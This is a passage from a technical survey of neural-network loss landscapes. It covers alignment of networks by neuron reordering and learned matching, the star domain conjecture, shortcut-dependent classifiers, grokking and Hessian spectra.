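Learned matching starts from the transformation of network B found by weight matching. At each step it draws λ between 0.4 and 0.6, mixes network A with the transformed B, computes the task loss of the mixture on some training examples, and adjusts the transformation to lower that loss. Only the transformation changes, so B computes the same function throughout.

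For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 after weight matching and 0.00 after learned matching. When the residual stream could only be permuted, learned matching left a barrier of 0.45. For two small GPT-2 models, the barrier fell from 4.35 without alignment to 1.57 with weight matching and 0.41 with learned matching. Learned matching hardly changed the order of neurons and heads that weight matching had found, and nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

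Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the approach to much larger models. Their method, dual learned matching, transforms both networks instead of holding one fixed, and draws λ from the whole range between 0 and 1. They prove that anything achievable by transforming both networks is also achievable by transforming one, so the advantage must come from easier optimization. The table shows their barriers for image transformers (ViT) on ImageNet and for Pythia language models on text from Wikipedia (WikiText).

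| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching alone barely lowers the barrier here and sometimes raises it. After dual matching, the barrier for Pythia-160M is 0.18 with the transformations inside attention heads and 0.37 without them.

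How well the method works depends on more than model size. Dual matching lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, but only from 8.10 to 1.53 for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training also matter. A barrier of 0.66 is not negligible either. The two ViT-Large networks label 86% and 83% of ImageNet images correctly, while the worst network on the line between them labels 69% correctly.

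For language models, the loss also varies more along the segment than the low barriers indicate. Li and Shen report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better predictions. The two Pythia-6.9B models have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0. After alignment, perplexity drops to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the segment, rises to 15.7 at the midpoint and falls to 9.8 near the other end. The loss at the midpoint is 0.18 higher than at the ends, which is the reported barrier, but 0.48 higher than at the lowest point on the segment. For Pythia-160M, the reported barrier is also 0.18, but the loss peaks a little off the midpoint, at 0.60 above its lowest value on the segment.

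The dips probably occur because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, the same kind of text on which they measured the barrier. That training leaves the end networks' functions unchanged, but it can adapt the mixtures to the text. The mixtures do much worse than the end networks on other tasks. On SciQ, a science quiz, the original Pythia-1B answers 84% of the questions correctly, while the aligned mixture answers 64% correctly. The segment may therefore have fairly low loss on WikiText but still leave the low-loss region for the broader data on which the models were trained.

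### Straight lines without alignment

Width might help because wider networks have more ways to order their neurons. Ito and colleagues tested this by averaging very wide networks without any reordering. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the averaged network's accuracy rose with width until it came close to that of the originals.

The loss stayed higher than at the ends, and the two-neuron version of the toy network shows why. Its loss is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 1)². Suppose network A uses only the first neuron, with u₁ = v₁ = 1, and network B uses only the second, with u₂ = v₂ = 1. At the midpoint all four weights are ½, so the output is ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is half the target. The loss there is 0.25, and doubling the output would reduce it to zero.

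Ito and colleagues found much the same in wide networks. Each network relies on a small share of its neurons, and two networks rarely rely on the same ones, so averaging their weights works like running both networks side by side with smaller outputs. This leaves the predicted label unchanged but makes the prediction less confident, which raises the loss. They therefore multiplied the outputs by a constant, chosen on a fifth of the test images. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the barrier at the midpoint was then 0.087 without reordering the neurons and 0.173 with it. Without reordering, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

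Scaling the outputs by a constant is the same as scaling the last layer's weights, which moves the network off the straight segment. The result therefore supports a slightly bent low-loss path, but the loss still rises along the segment itself. The result also depends on strong weight decay, the penalty that pulls weights toward zero during training. With a weaker penalty, large barriers returned for both VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

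Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*. They found that the barrier after reordering follows a double descent as width increases instead of falling steadily. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a theorem about shrinking barriers but explicitly does not claim that straight lines connect the networks.

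Another way to avoid alignment is to design networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues study layers in which part of each weight is fixed and stays the same across training runs. If the fixed parts are large enough, each neuron tends to take on the same role in every run, and straight lines between the trained networks can have low loss without reordering the neurons.

Making neurons formally different removes symmetry in practice only if they also behave differently on the data. A neuron with no input from one pixel may still be swappable with a neuron that receives every pixel, because the missing brightness can be estimated from neighboring pixels. Fixing large parts of a network also limits what it can learn. Low barriers in these modified networks show that symmetry was a cause of the barriers in ordinary networks, but the designers deliberately changed the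 loss landscape.

### Accuracy near the ends and in random directions

Most studies focus on the midpoint of a segment because the loss usually peaks there, but Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, also examined points near the ends. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, paired them up and aligned each pair by weight matching. At 16 times the normal width, moving a tenth of the way from one network toward its aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without alignment, the same move lowered it by 0.07 points. At normal and double width, the gains were negligible and the barriers remained large even after alignment.

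They also replaced the partner with a random point at the same distance. Accuracy changed by 0.002 points on average a tenth of the way toward that point, and varied little along the entire segment. When they put the random point five times as far away, accuracy held for a short stretch and then dropped sharply.

A random step spreads its length over millions of weights, while a step toward another trained, unaligned network changes the weights in a coordinated way. A network can therefore have plenty of room in random directions and still face a high barrier within a similar distance in a particular direction. Measurements along random lines will rarely detect such barriers. However, these results concern accuracy, which can stay constant while the loss rises.

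### What a low barrier establishes

A low barrier after alignment proves that a straight low-loss segment connects network A to an equivalent copy of network B. This tells us something about the landscape, since the barriers of 4 to 6 between unaligned transformers could have meant that the networks had nothing in common, but it covers only one pair at a time. Convexity requires low loss along the straight line between any two points in a region, including networks that ordinary training would not find. Even among trained networks, barriers can separate those that solve a task by different strategies. The star domain conjecture is weaker than convexity, since it requires only one network with straight low-loss lines to all the others, and it needs its own tests.

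The way researchers find an alignment also limits what they can conclude from it. Weight matching doesn't use the loss, so when it produces a low barrier, the alignment was not chosen for that. Learned matching chooses the alignment by minimizing the loss on the same segment where the barrier is then measured. Measuring the barrier on new examples guards against overfitting to the training examples, but a segment chosen this way, like a trained curved path, is poor evidence about typical segments.

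Alignment also changes the region being studied, because it keeps only one copy of each network. Volume estimates use the raw parameter space, which contains all the copies and the barriers between them. For example, flipping the sign of all the query and key weights in an attention head does not change their product, so the head works as before. Halfway between the original and flipped versions, those weights are all zero, and the head's attention no longer depends on the words in the input. If low loss depends on that head, the low-loss region is not convex, however low the barriers are after alignment.

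The number of reordered copies usually cancels out when we compare networks of the same architecture. The fully connected network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 copies of each solution, and a measurement centered on one copy may miss all the others. But the number of copies is the same for every solution whose neurons all differ.

Continuous symmetries are harder to dismiss, because the regions around equivalent networks can differ in measured size. In the toy network with loss (uv − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. Rescaling the weights maps the region visible from one point exactly onto the region visible from the other, and the two regions have equal area. Scherlis and Belrose weight each region by the distribution of random starting weights, which makes the two sizes unequal. If that distribution is a standard normal, its density is about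 10^21 times lower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so the region around (10, 0.1) counts as far smaller and the network there as far more complex.

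## Whether solutions form a star-shaped set

At ordinary widths, barriers remain between most trained networks even after their neurons are reordered. Sonthalia and colleagues conjecture that the solutions still form a star-shaped set, in which straight low-loss segments connect one central network to all the others, and they have trained candidates for that network. Barriers between the candidates and other networks are much lower than the barriers among those other networks, but often far from zero.

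### The star domain conjecture

Let S be the set of solutions, the parameter settings that minimize the training loss. The conjecture is that for any tolerance ε > 0 there is a width beyond which S contains a star model θ\*. Every other solution θ then has a reordering of its neurons, θ̃, with

B(θ̃, θ\*) < ε

where B is the loss barrier, measured above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Each solution gets its own reordering to match the star model, and two ordinary solutions may have a high barrier between them. If reordering could connect every pair, as Entezari and colleagues conjectured, every solution would be a star model.

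Sonthalia and colleagues first conjectured that if the set of solutions becomes convex after reordering at some width h, it becomes star-shaped at a fixed fraction of h. The published version of the conjecture omits this comparison, though they still argue that the star shape appears before convexity.

The conjecture cannot cover every minimum. On the toy network's curve uv = 1, the loss at the midpoint between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) is about 600, and more extreme rescaling raises it without limit. The same happens from any other point on the curve, so none of these minima is a star point. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that barriers between exact minima can be arbitrarily high in any network that allows such rescaling in its last two layers. Under a mild extra condition, this holds even after reordering the neurons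 in the last hidden layer. They suggest that straight low-loss lines appear in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the minima. Sonthalia and colleagues restrict their conjecture to minima that SGD could reach, and it is plausible only with that restriction.

### Training a star model

Their algorithm, Starlight, starts from a set of source networks, 50 in the main experiments, trained separately with different random seeds. It also needs a candidate star model θ. At the start of each pass through the data, weight matching aligns every source with the candidate. At each training step, Starlight picks a source θₙ and a number t between 0 and 1 at random. It computes the loss of the network at (1 − t)θ + tθₙ on a few training examples and updates the candidate:

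θ ← θ − η(1 − t)∇L

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the sampled point. The factor 1 − t appears because moving the candidate moves the sampled point only 1 − t times as far. The sources stay fixed except for the order of their neurons. This resembles training the bend point of a path, but with 50 endpoints instead of two.

Low barriers to the sources are weak evidence for the conjecture, because Starlight trains the candidate star model to have them. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore test the candidate on held-out networks, usually five, which they train the same way but do not use as sources. They reorder each held-out network to match the candidate and measure the loss at 11 evenly spaced points on the segment between them.

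For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier between the star model and its source networks was essentially zero. The barrier was 0.078 between the star model and the held-out networks, compared with 0.383 between two ordinary networks after reordering. In a larger check with 15 held-out networks, the highest barrier to the star model was 0.117, while the lowest between two ordinary networks was 0.255. The table gives training losses and barriers for several networks.

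| Network and dataset | Loss of an ordinary network | Loss of the star model | Barrier, ordinary pair | Barrier, star model to held-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.281 | 0.336 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4.634 | 1.729 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.635 | 6.920 | 3.735 |
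| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

The star model's barrier is lower in every row, by between 46% and 80%, but barriers of 2.794 and 3.735 still mean high loss along the segment. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their results as a lower bound on the evidence, since more sources or better reorderings might lower the barriers further. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell from about 0.19 with 10 sources to 0.078 with 50, and was still falling. A high barrier therefore cannot refute the conjecture, because a better star model may exist that the search did not find.

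Increasing width also lowers the barriers. In a Wide ResNet at eight times the normal width, the barrier was about 0.004 between the star model and an ordinary network, and 0.012 between two ordinary networks. The star model's barrier was roughly a third of the ordinary one across the widths tested, so it falls below any fixed tolerance at a smaller width. But the experiments found no width at which the star model's barrier vanished and the ordinary barrier remained.

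### A star model with a high loss of its own

A star point must belong to the set. The star model for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 has a training loss of 0.635, about a hundred times that of an ordinary network, so it cannot be a star point of a region limited to training losses below 0.1.

A high loss at the star model also makes the barrier look smaller, because the formula subtracts the weighted average of the two end losses. If the loss on the DenseNet segment peaks at the midpoint, the peak is the barrier of 3.735 plus the average end loss of 0.32, or about 4.06, not far below the untrained loss of 4.6.

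In one check with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Starlight sampled only the midpoints of the segments. This lowered the barrier from 0.084 to 0.018 but raised the star model's own loss from 0.001 to 0.082. The highest loss on the segment was about 0.085 with the usual sampling and at least 0.082 with midpoint sampling, so the loss threshold needed to contain the whole segment hardly changed.

### Exact answers for two-layer networks

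In simple models, the zero-loss solutions can be described exactly. In *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, Lin, Li and Wu (2024) study a two-layer ReLU network, the student, that learns to reproduce a smaller one, the teacher. The teacher sums the outputs of M neurons, each of which responds to a different input coordinate. The student has zero loss only if each of its neurons either has all its weights at zero or is a scaled copy of one teacher neuron. The copies of each teacher neuron must add up to the original.

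A straight segment between two solutions has zero loss throughout exactly when every student neuron either copies the same teacher neuron in both solutions or is off in at least one of them.

By this condition, the solutions for a teacher with two neurons and a student with three are star-shaped but not convex after alignment. Each solution can be described by listing the teacher neuron that each student neuron copies, with 0 for a student neuron that is off. The solution (1, 2, 0) has straight zero-loss segments to (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Every solution contains at least one copy of each teacher neuron, so it can be reordered to begin with 1, 2 and then connected to (1, 2, 0), which is therefore a star model. But no reordering connects (1, 2, 1) to (1, 2, 2) by such a segment, because they contain different numbers of copies of each teacher neuron.

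Without alignment, the solutions do not even form a star-shaped set. In any candidate star point, some student neuron copies teacher neuron 1, but in another solution that same neuron copies teacher neuron 2. The segment between these two solutions has positive loss.

Lin and colleagues prove a result about finite sets of solutions, without using alignment. If the student is wide enough, k randomly chosen solutions probably share a center, which is a zero-loss network connected to each of them by a straight zero-loss segment. To build the center, the proof needs, for each teacher neuron, a student neuron that copies it in one or more of the k solutions and is off in any others. A given student neuron is less likely to meet this condition as k grows, so the width the proof requires grows roughly as M^k, where M is the number of teacher neurons. With four teacher neurons, M^k is 16 for two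 solutions and about 10^30 for 50.

Linear networks, which have no ReLU step, need much less width. With L layers, a width above 1 + k(L − 1) is enough for almost every choice of k solutions to share a center. An exception occurs in a network with four hidden neurons, incoming weights a and outgoing weights b, which returns its input unchanged when a · b = 1. The solutions a = b = (1, 0, 0, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0, 0, 0) share no center, because a center would need a₁ + b₁ = 2 to keep the output correct on the segment to the first solution and a₁ + b₁ = −2 on the segment to the second.

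Lin and colleagues also trained centers for practical networks. For five VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the highest loss along the straight line between two networks averaged 6.21, compared with 0.005 along the two-segment path through a center. They did not align the networks. They tested the center only on the five networks they had trained it to reach, so the result supports a shared center for a small set of solutions but not for all solutions.

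Sonthalia and colleagues state a theorem for two-layer linear networks with one input and two weight vectors of length 1. According to the theorem, a randomly drawn solution is a star model with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. Their argument works for typical solutions, which spread their weight over many neurons, but it does not hold for every solution, as the theorem requires.

Suppose the network should return its input unchanged. The two weight vectors must then be equal, so each solution is a single vector of length 1. One solution puts all its weight on one neuron, and another spreads it evenly over 10,000 neurons. These two solutions are almost perpendicular however their neurons are ordered. Any third solution is therefore about 45 degrees or more from at least one of them, and at the midpoint of the segment joining that pair, the output is more than 14% too small. The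 full set has no star model at a small enough tolerance, so the theorem can hold only for almost all solutions.

Their experiment with trained linear networks fits this weaker version. They trained 100 networks at each width and counted those with barriers below 0.001 to all the others after reordering. The share was 5% with 2 hidden neurons, 25% with 4, 60% with 8 and 100% with 32. With 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons, only some of the solutions were star models of the sample.

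### Robust and typical solutions of a perceptron

In *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) identify which solutions are star points in an even simpler model, a single neuron called a perceptron. Its N weights form a vector W of fixed length, so solutions lie on a sphere, and the shortest arcs on that sphere replace straight segments. A solution must satisfy W · ξ/√N ≥ κ for each of αN random inputs ξ. When κ is negative, each requirement removes a cap smaller than half the sphere, and the remaining set is not convex.

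A solution's margin is the lowest of these values. Solutions drawn at random, which Annesi and colleagues call typical, only just meet the requirements and have margin κ. Moving along the arc from a typical solution toward another solution with margin k changes the values. For an input where the typical solution is exactly at the limit, the worst-case change is proportional to k − pκ, where p is the cosine of the angle between the two solutions. The arc therefore stays in the solution set only if k is at least pκ.

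For κ = −0.5 and α = 1, this threshold is about −0.171. Solutions with a higher margin are connected to almost all typical solutions by arcs that stay in the set. Typical solutions have a margin of −0.5, which is below the threshold, so the arc between two of them leaves the set. The solution set is star-shaped, but its star points are exponentially rare. A volume measurement that followed arcs from a typical solution would miss nearly the whole set.

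With the usual cross-entropy loss, SGD finds atypical perceptron solutions, which lie in a large region where the arcs between them stay inside the solution set. This part of the result does not carry over to ordinary deep networks, which still have barriers between them. Annesi and colleagues derive their results with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and check them in simulations. As the number of requirements per weight grows, barriers appear even between typical solutions and the most robust ones, and the set is no longer star-shaped.

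Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, find a similar change in a two-layer network with 1,000 trainable weights. Each hidden neuron receives separate inputs, so reordering is not an issue. With 200 training examples, they describe the set of solutions as star-shaped. With 1,800, close to the most that gradient descent can fit, the trained networks lie on spikes around a narrow center. To look for central solutions, they pulled five networks together while keeping them in the low-loss region. The resulting solutions had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but there were still barriers between them. Curved low-loss paths joined them, so the region was connected, but the search found no star point.

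### Having a star point and being one

The star domain conjecture is about one special network, but volume estimators follow straight rays from an ordinary network, without alignment. These rays may therefore miss part of the low-loss region even if the conjecture is true.

After alignment, the barriers between ordinary pairs of networks in the table range from 0.383 to 6.920, so a low-loss region with a threshold of 0.1 contains trained networks for which the straight line between them leaves the region. Alignment was meant to lower the barriers, and the estimators do not use it. In a small test without alignment, on image transformers trained on MNIST, Sonthalia and colleagues found a barrier of 5.687 between ordinary networks and 2.312 between the star model and held-out networks.

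Scherlis and Belrose do not rely on the conjecture, because their local volume covers only the star-shaped part of the low-loss region around the anchor. Citing the conjecture to treat local volume as the volume of the whole region would be an error.

Using a star model as the anchor would not solve the problem, because it has low barriers only to aligned copies of other networks. The star model is also a different network from the one whose volume a researcher wants to know, and the researcher would have to train it separately for each task using Starlight.

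How much the missing part matters depends on what the researcher wants to measure. An estimate of the low-loss region's volume leaves out everything behind a barrier. The omission matters less for a behavioral neighborhood, because most other trained networks have different outputs from the anchor and so fall outside it anyway. Scherlis and Belrose expect a star-shaped set to fit such neighborhoods better. Copies of the anchor with reordered neurons are an exception, because they have the same outputs and so belong in the neighborhood.

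Barriers between a few trained networks also do not reveal what share of the volume is hidden.

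## Networks with equal loss that generalize differently

A low-loss region depends on the examples used to compute the loss, and the networks inside it can treat other examples very differently. This can happen even in a convex region. For example, a linear model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can be trained on examples where the two inputs are equal and the correct answer is their common value. The loss is zero wherever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The solution (1, 0) uses only the first input and (0, 1) uses only the second, yet every point on the straight segment between them has zero loss.

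Suppose the first input reflects an object's shape and the second its usual background. In a new example the background is misleading, so x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and the correct answer is 1. The model at (1 − λ, λ) outputs 1 − 2λ, so its squared error is 4λ². The error grows from 0 at λ = 0 to 4 at λ = 1, although the training loss is the same along the whole segment.

### Clusters of text classifiers

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network on a new task. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common view that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point typically stay in one basin. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found exceptions among copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. They studied 100 copies fine-tuned on MNLI (judging whether one sentence implies another), 100 on QQP (judging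 whether two questions ask the same thing) and 48 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English). All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and, for MNLI and QQP, in the random starting weights of the final layer.

The MNLI networks came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which had already found that they differ greatly on HANS. This diagnostic set contains sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The dog scared the cat" doesn't imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a network that relies on word overlap will answer that it does. The networks' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 5% to 55%.

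To group the networks, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 validation examples at steps of one tenth along the straight line between each pair. They then computed the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. If the loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3, rises to 0.45, falls to 0.3 and ends at 0.5, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.15 because of the barrier between the two low points. They used the gap as a distance and applied spectral clustering, a method that groups points separated by small distances.

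The table gives each cluster's average score on each task, measured by accuracy for MNLI, F1 for QQP and the Matthews correlation for CoLA. A perfect score is 1 on all three. The diagnostic sets are the word-overlap part of HANS for MNLI, question pairs with reordered words for QQP, and sentences from unfamiliar linguistics papers for CoLA.

| Task | Ordinary examples, larger cluster | Ordinary examples, smaller cluster | Diagnostic set, larger cluster | Diagnostic set, smaller cluster |
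|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The split is clearest on MNLI, where the smaller cluster has 12 networks. They do almost as well as the others on ordinary examples but much worse on pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. But they do better on pairs designed to defeat another shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any phrase inside it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses syntax, sometimes badly, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. Even the larger cluster scores well below the 50% expected from guessing on the word-overlap pairs, so it generalizes well only in comparison with the smaller one.

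The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic set, and ordinary examples separate them more cleanly, so the difference may partly reflect general quality. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contains only one network.

Reordered neurons are unlikely to explain the barriers, since the networks started from the same pretrained weights and a search for a better order within attention heads left the order unchanged. The distance between two networks' weights also predicted the clusters well, so the barriers may add little information beyond distance. The pattern depends on pretraining. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, had convexity gaps of a similar size but no clear clusters, and did better on word overlap.

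MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along curved paths between networks from the two MNLI clusters, so the clusters can belong to one connected low-loss region. However, the loss on the word-overlap pairs peaked partway along these paths. Behavior also varied within a cluster. On straight lines between networks that relied on word overlap, the HANS loss was much lower in the middle than at the ends, though accuracy did not always improve.

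### Networks that rely on a planted cue

The BERT networks developed their shortcuts by chance, but in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained some networks to use a shortcut and others not to. In one dataset, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position depended on the correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box because it was easier to detect than the object. Networks trained on images without boxes ignored the box when it was present. Both kinds therefore did well on images with boxes.

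Lubana and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, either moving the box to a random position or replacing the image behind it. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes leave the loss of both unaffected. The two kinds of network are not mechanistically similar by this test.

For ResNet-18 and VGG-13, low-loss quadratic curves connected the two kinds of network, but straight lines between them had loss barriers even after reordering the neurons. The networks' responses to a moved box changed along the curves, so a curve trained on images with boxes did not keep the loss low when the boxes were in random positions.

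In a second test, Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on images in which a box was a partly reliable cue and fine-tuned them for another 100 passes through images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the networks stayed linearly connected to their earlier versions and continued to rely on the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the networks from their earlier versions, and they stopped relying on the box.

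This suggested a training method called connectivity-based fine-tuning, which uses 2,500 images without the cue and adds two terms to the loss. The first creates a barrier between the fine-tuned network and the original by pushing the loss toward 1 around the middle of the straight line connecting them. The second makes the network's average internal response to each class similar with and without the cue.

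On CIFAR-10, with boxes in 60% of the original training images, ResNet-18 had 23.6% accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. The new method raised this to 73.4%. Accuracy was still 69.3% without the barrier term, so most of the gain did not require the barrier. The barrier mattered more on a harder CIFAR-100 version, where accuracy was 36.4% with the term and 17.5% without it. When Lubana and colleagues removed the second term instead, some networks learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, so they had a barrier and a new behavior but still depended on the cue.

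### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) confirms parts of this pattern in small language models trained from scratch on sentences that fit two grammar rules, one based on word order and the other on sentence structure. On test sentences that separate the rules, a model scores 0% if it follows word order and 100% if it follows structure. Across 80 random seeds, scores clustered at these two extremes for several mixtures of training data. Models trained on the same mixture can therefore learn opposite rules, but we can't tell from the scores whether barriers separate the two groups.

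Zhang and colleagues also tested their bent low-loss paths between AdamW and Muon models on a different kind of text from the training data. Along part of the path, the loss on this text fell below the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, whereas BERT's loss on the word-overlap pairs peaked between the ends. In both cases, behavior varied while the ordinary loss stayed low.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that linearly interpolating between the weights of an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Thinking model, which reasons at length first, produces models that work well. If so, two models can be linearly connected and still behave differently. None of these studies tests whether barriers separate language models that generalize differently, so it is still unknown whether larger models have clusters like those found in BERT.

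### Grokking inside the low-loss region

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and generalizing to new ones. In the standard example, a small transformer learns addition modulo 97 from a random half of all number pairs. It soon answers those pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other half rises only much later.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* explains the delay in grokking as movement within the region of low training loss. Training first reaches a part of this region where networks fail on the validation pairs. After every training answer is correct, the training loss can keep falling as the network becomes more confident. Further training can move the network to the part of the region where the validation loss is also low.

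When the training and validation sets are the same size, the loss over all pairs is the average of their two losses. If that average is below ε, the training loss must be below 2ε. The networks with loss below ε over all pairs therefore form a subset of the region with training loss below 2ε, and the other networks in that region do worse on the validation pairs.

A different split can stop training from reaching that subset. The paper's experiment kept the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) in the same half, so no validation pair had a mirror image in the training data. In ten runs, validation accuracy remained low, although the network, training settings and amount of data stayed the same. Grokking gradually returned as the share of mirrored pairs kept together fell toward 70%, compared with about 50% in a random split.

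These runs do not prove that a low-loss path connects the networks that memorize to those that generalize. The paper's path searches connected networks trained on all the pairs. A grokking run moves in small steps from one kind of network to the other, but its training loss spikes during the transition, so the run may temporarily leave the low-loss region if the loss threshold is low.

Even if the region is connected, we can't tell from its total volume how its networks generalize. Suppose we measure volume using the distribution of starting weights, and networks that generalize take up 10^−1000 of parameter space while networks that only memorize take up 10^−900. The total is almost exactly 10^−900, and it would hardly change if the generalizing part were a billion times larger. If the two numbers were swapped, the total would be the same, but nearly all of the region would consist of networks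 that generalize.

Measuring from an anchor doesn't fully solve this problem. In the linear model at the start of this section, a straight line from (1, 0) leads to networks that rely on the other input, with no change in training loss. A behavioral neighborhood measured on the training examples would also include these networks, because their outputs on those examples are identical. It would exclude them only if the comparison used examples where the two inputs differ.

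### Inferring behavior from barriers

Swapping two neurons in a network can create a barrier between the original and the reordered copy without changing the function, so a barrier alone does not show that two networks behave differently. Networks also have symmetries that reordering neurons does not cover. Theus and colleagues removed barriers between transformers that remained after reordering alone.

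Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains between two networks after allowing for all architectural symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. Their proof, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, establishes only the converse. They assume that each network relies on the simplest useful feature in its training data, and show that if two networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons makes them linearly connected. In that setting, two networks joined by a straight line of zero loss must therefore rely on equally complex features.

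The two-layer networks studied by Lin, Li and Wu provide a counterexample if the conjecture covers every zero-loss network and counts only reordering neurons as a symmetry. In the earlier example of a two-neuron teacher and three-neuron students, one student has two copies of the first teacher neuron and another has two copies of the second. Both compute the teacher's function exactly, but no ordering of their neurons gives a zero-loss line between them. Suppose the teacher computes relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), the two copies contribute equally, and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. Even with the best matching, the network halfway between the students outputs 0.73 instead of 1 for the input (1, −1). Lubana and colleagues limit their claim to networks that SGD finds, where it may hold more often.

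A low barrier between two networks also doesn't guarantee that they behave alike, as we can see from the linear model. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to matter little in practice, because they think SGD will learn all the useful features of equal complexity.

A sounder method is to measure the loss along the same line on altered data. If the loss stays low on images with the box in a random position, every network on the line can perform well without relying on the box. This method tests only the features that researchers thought to alter, so it would miss a shortcut that nobody suspected.

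## Pancake-shaped and filament-shaped regions in high dimensions

A barrier between two low-loss networks shows that a straight line can leave the low-loss region, but it doesn't measure how much of the region such lines miss. That depends partly on the region's widths, which can differ enormously between directions.

A pancake-shaped region is wide in many directions and narrow in a few, while a filament is long in a few directions and narrow in the rest. For example, a 100-dimensional ellipsoid with 95 half-widths of 10 and five of 0.01 is a pancake. An ellipsoid with five half-widths of 10 and 95 of 0.01 is a filament. The product of the half-widths is 10^85 for the pancake and 10^−185 for the filament, so the pancake has 10^270 times the volume.

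Random straight lines from the center hardly register this difference. In an N-dimensional ellipsoid with half-widths wᵢ, a random line typically leaves at a distance of about

√(N / Σ 1/wᵢ²)

The narrow directions dominate the sum. The distance is about 0.045 for the pancake and 0.010 for the filament, both far below 10.

### Hessian spectra

A Hessian eigenvalue λ gives a half-width of √(2ε/λ), so the spectrum, or full list of eigenvalues, also gives a list of widths. Sagun and colleagues in 2017 and Papyan in 2018 found that the spectra of trained networks have a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers far from it. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) still describes this pattern as characteristic of large networks. Training gradients also lie largely along the outlier directions, according to work cited in *Calibrating your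 confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026).

Later work describes the eigenvalues as following a power law, in which the k-th largest is proportional to k^−s for some fixed s. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) is an early example, and Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report the pattern in both image networks and language models. If s is 1, the millionth direction is 1,000 times as wide as the first, and the widths in between change gradually, so "wide" and "narrow" are matters of degree.

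Part of this structure can come from the architecture. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives exact eigenvalue counts for the main part of the Hessian in deep linear networks. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and weight matrices of rank 10, this part has 100 large eigenvalues, 1,800 smaller ones and 8,100 zeros. When the nonzero strengths in the weight matrices are nearly equal, the ratio of the large eigenvalues to the smaller ones is close to the number of layers.

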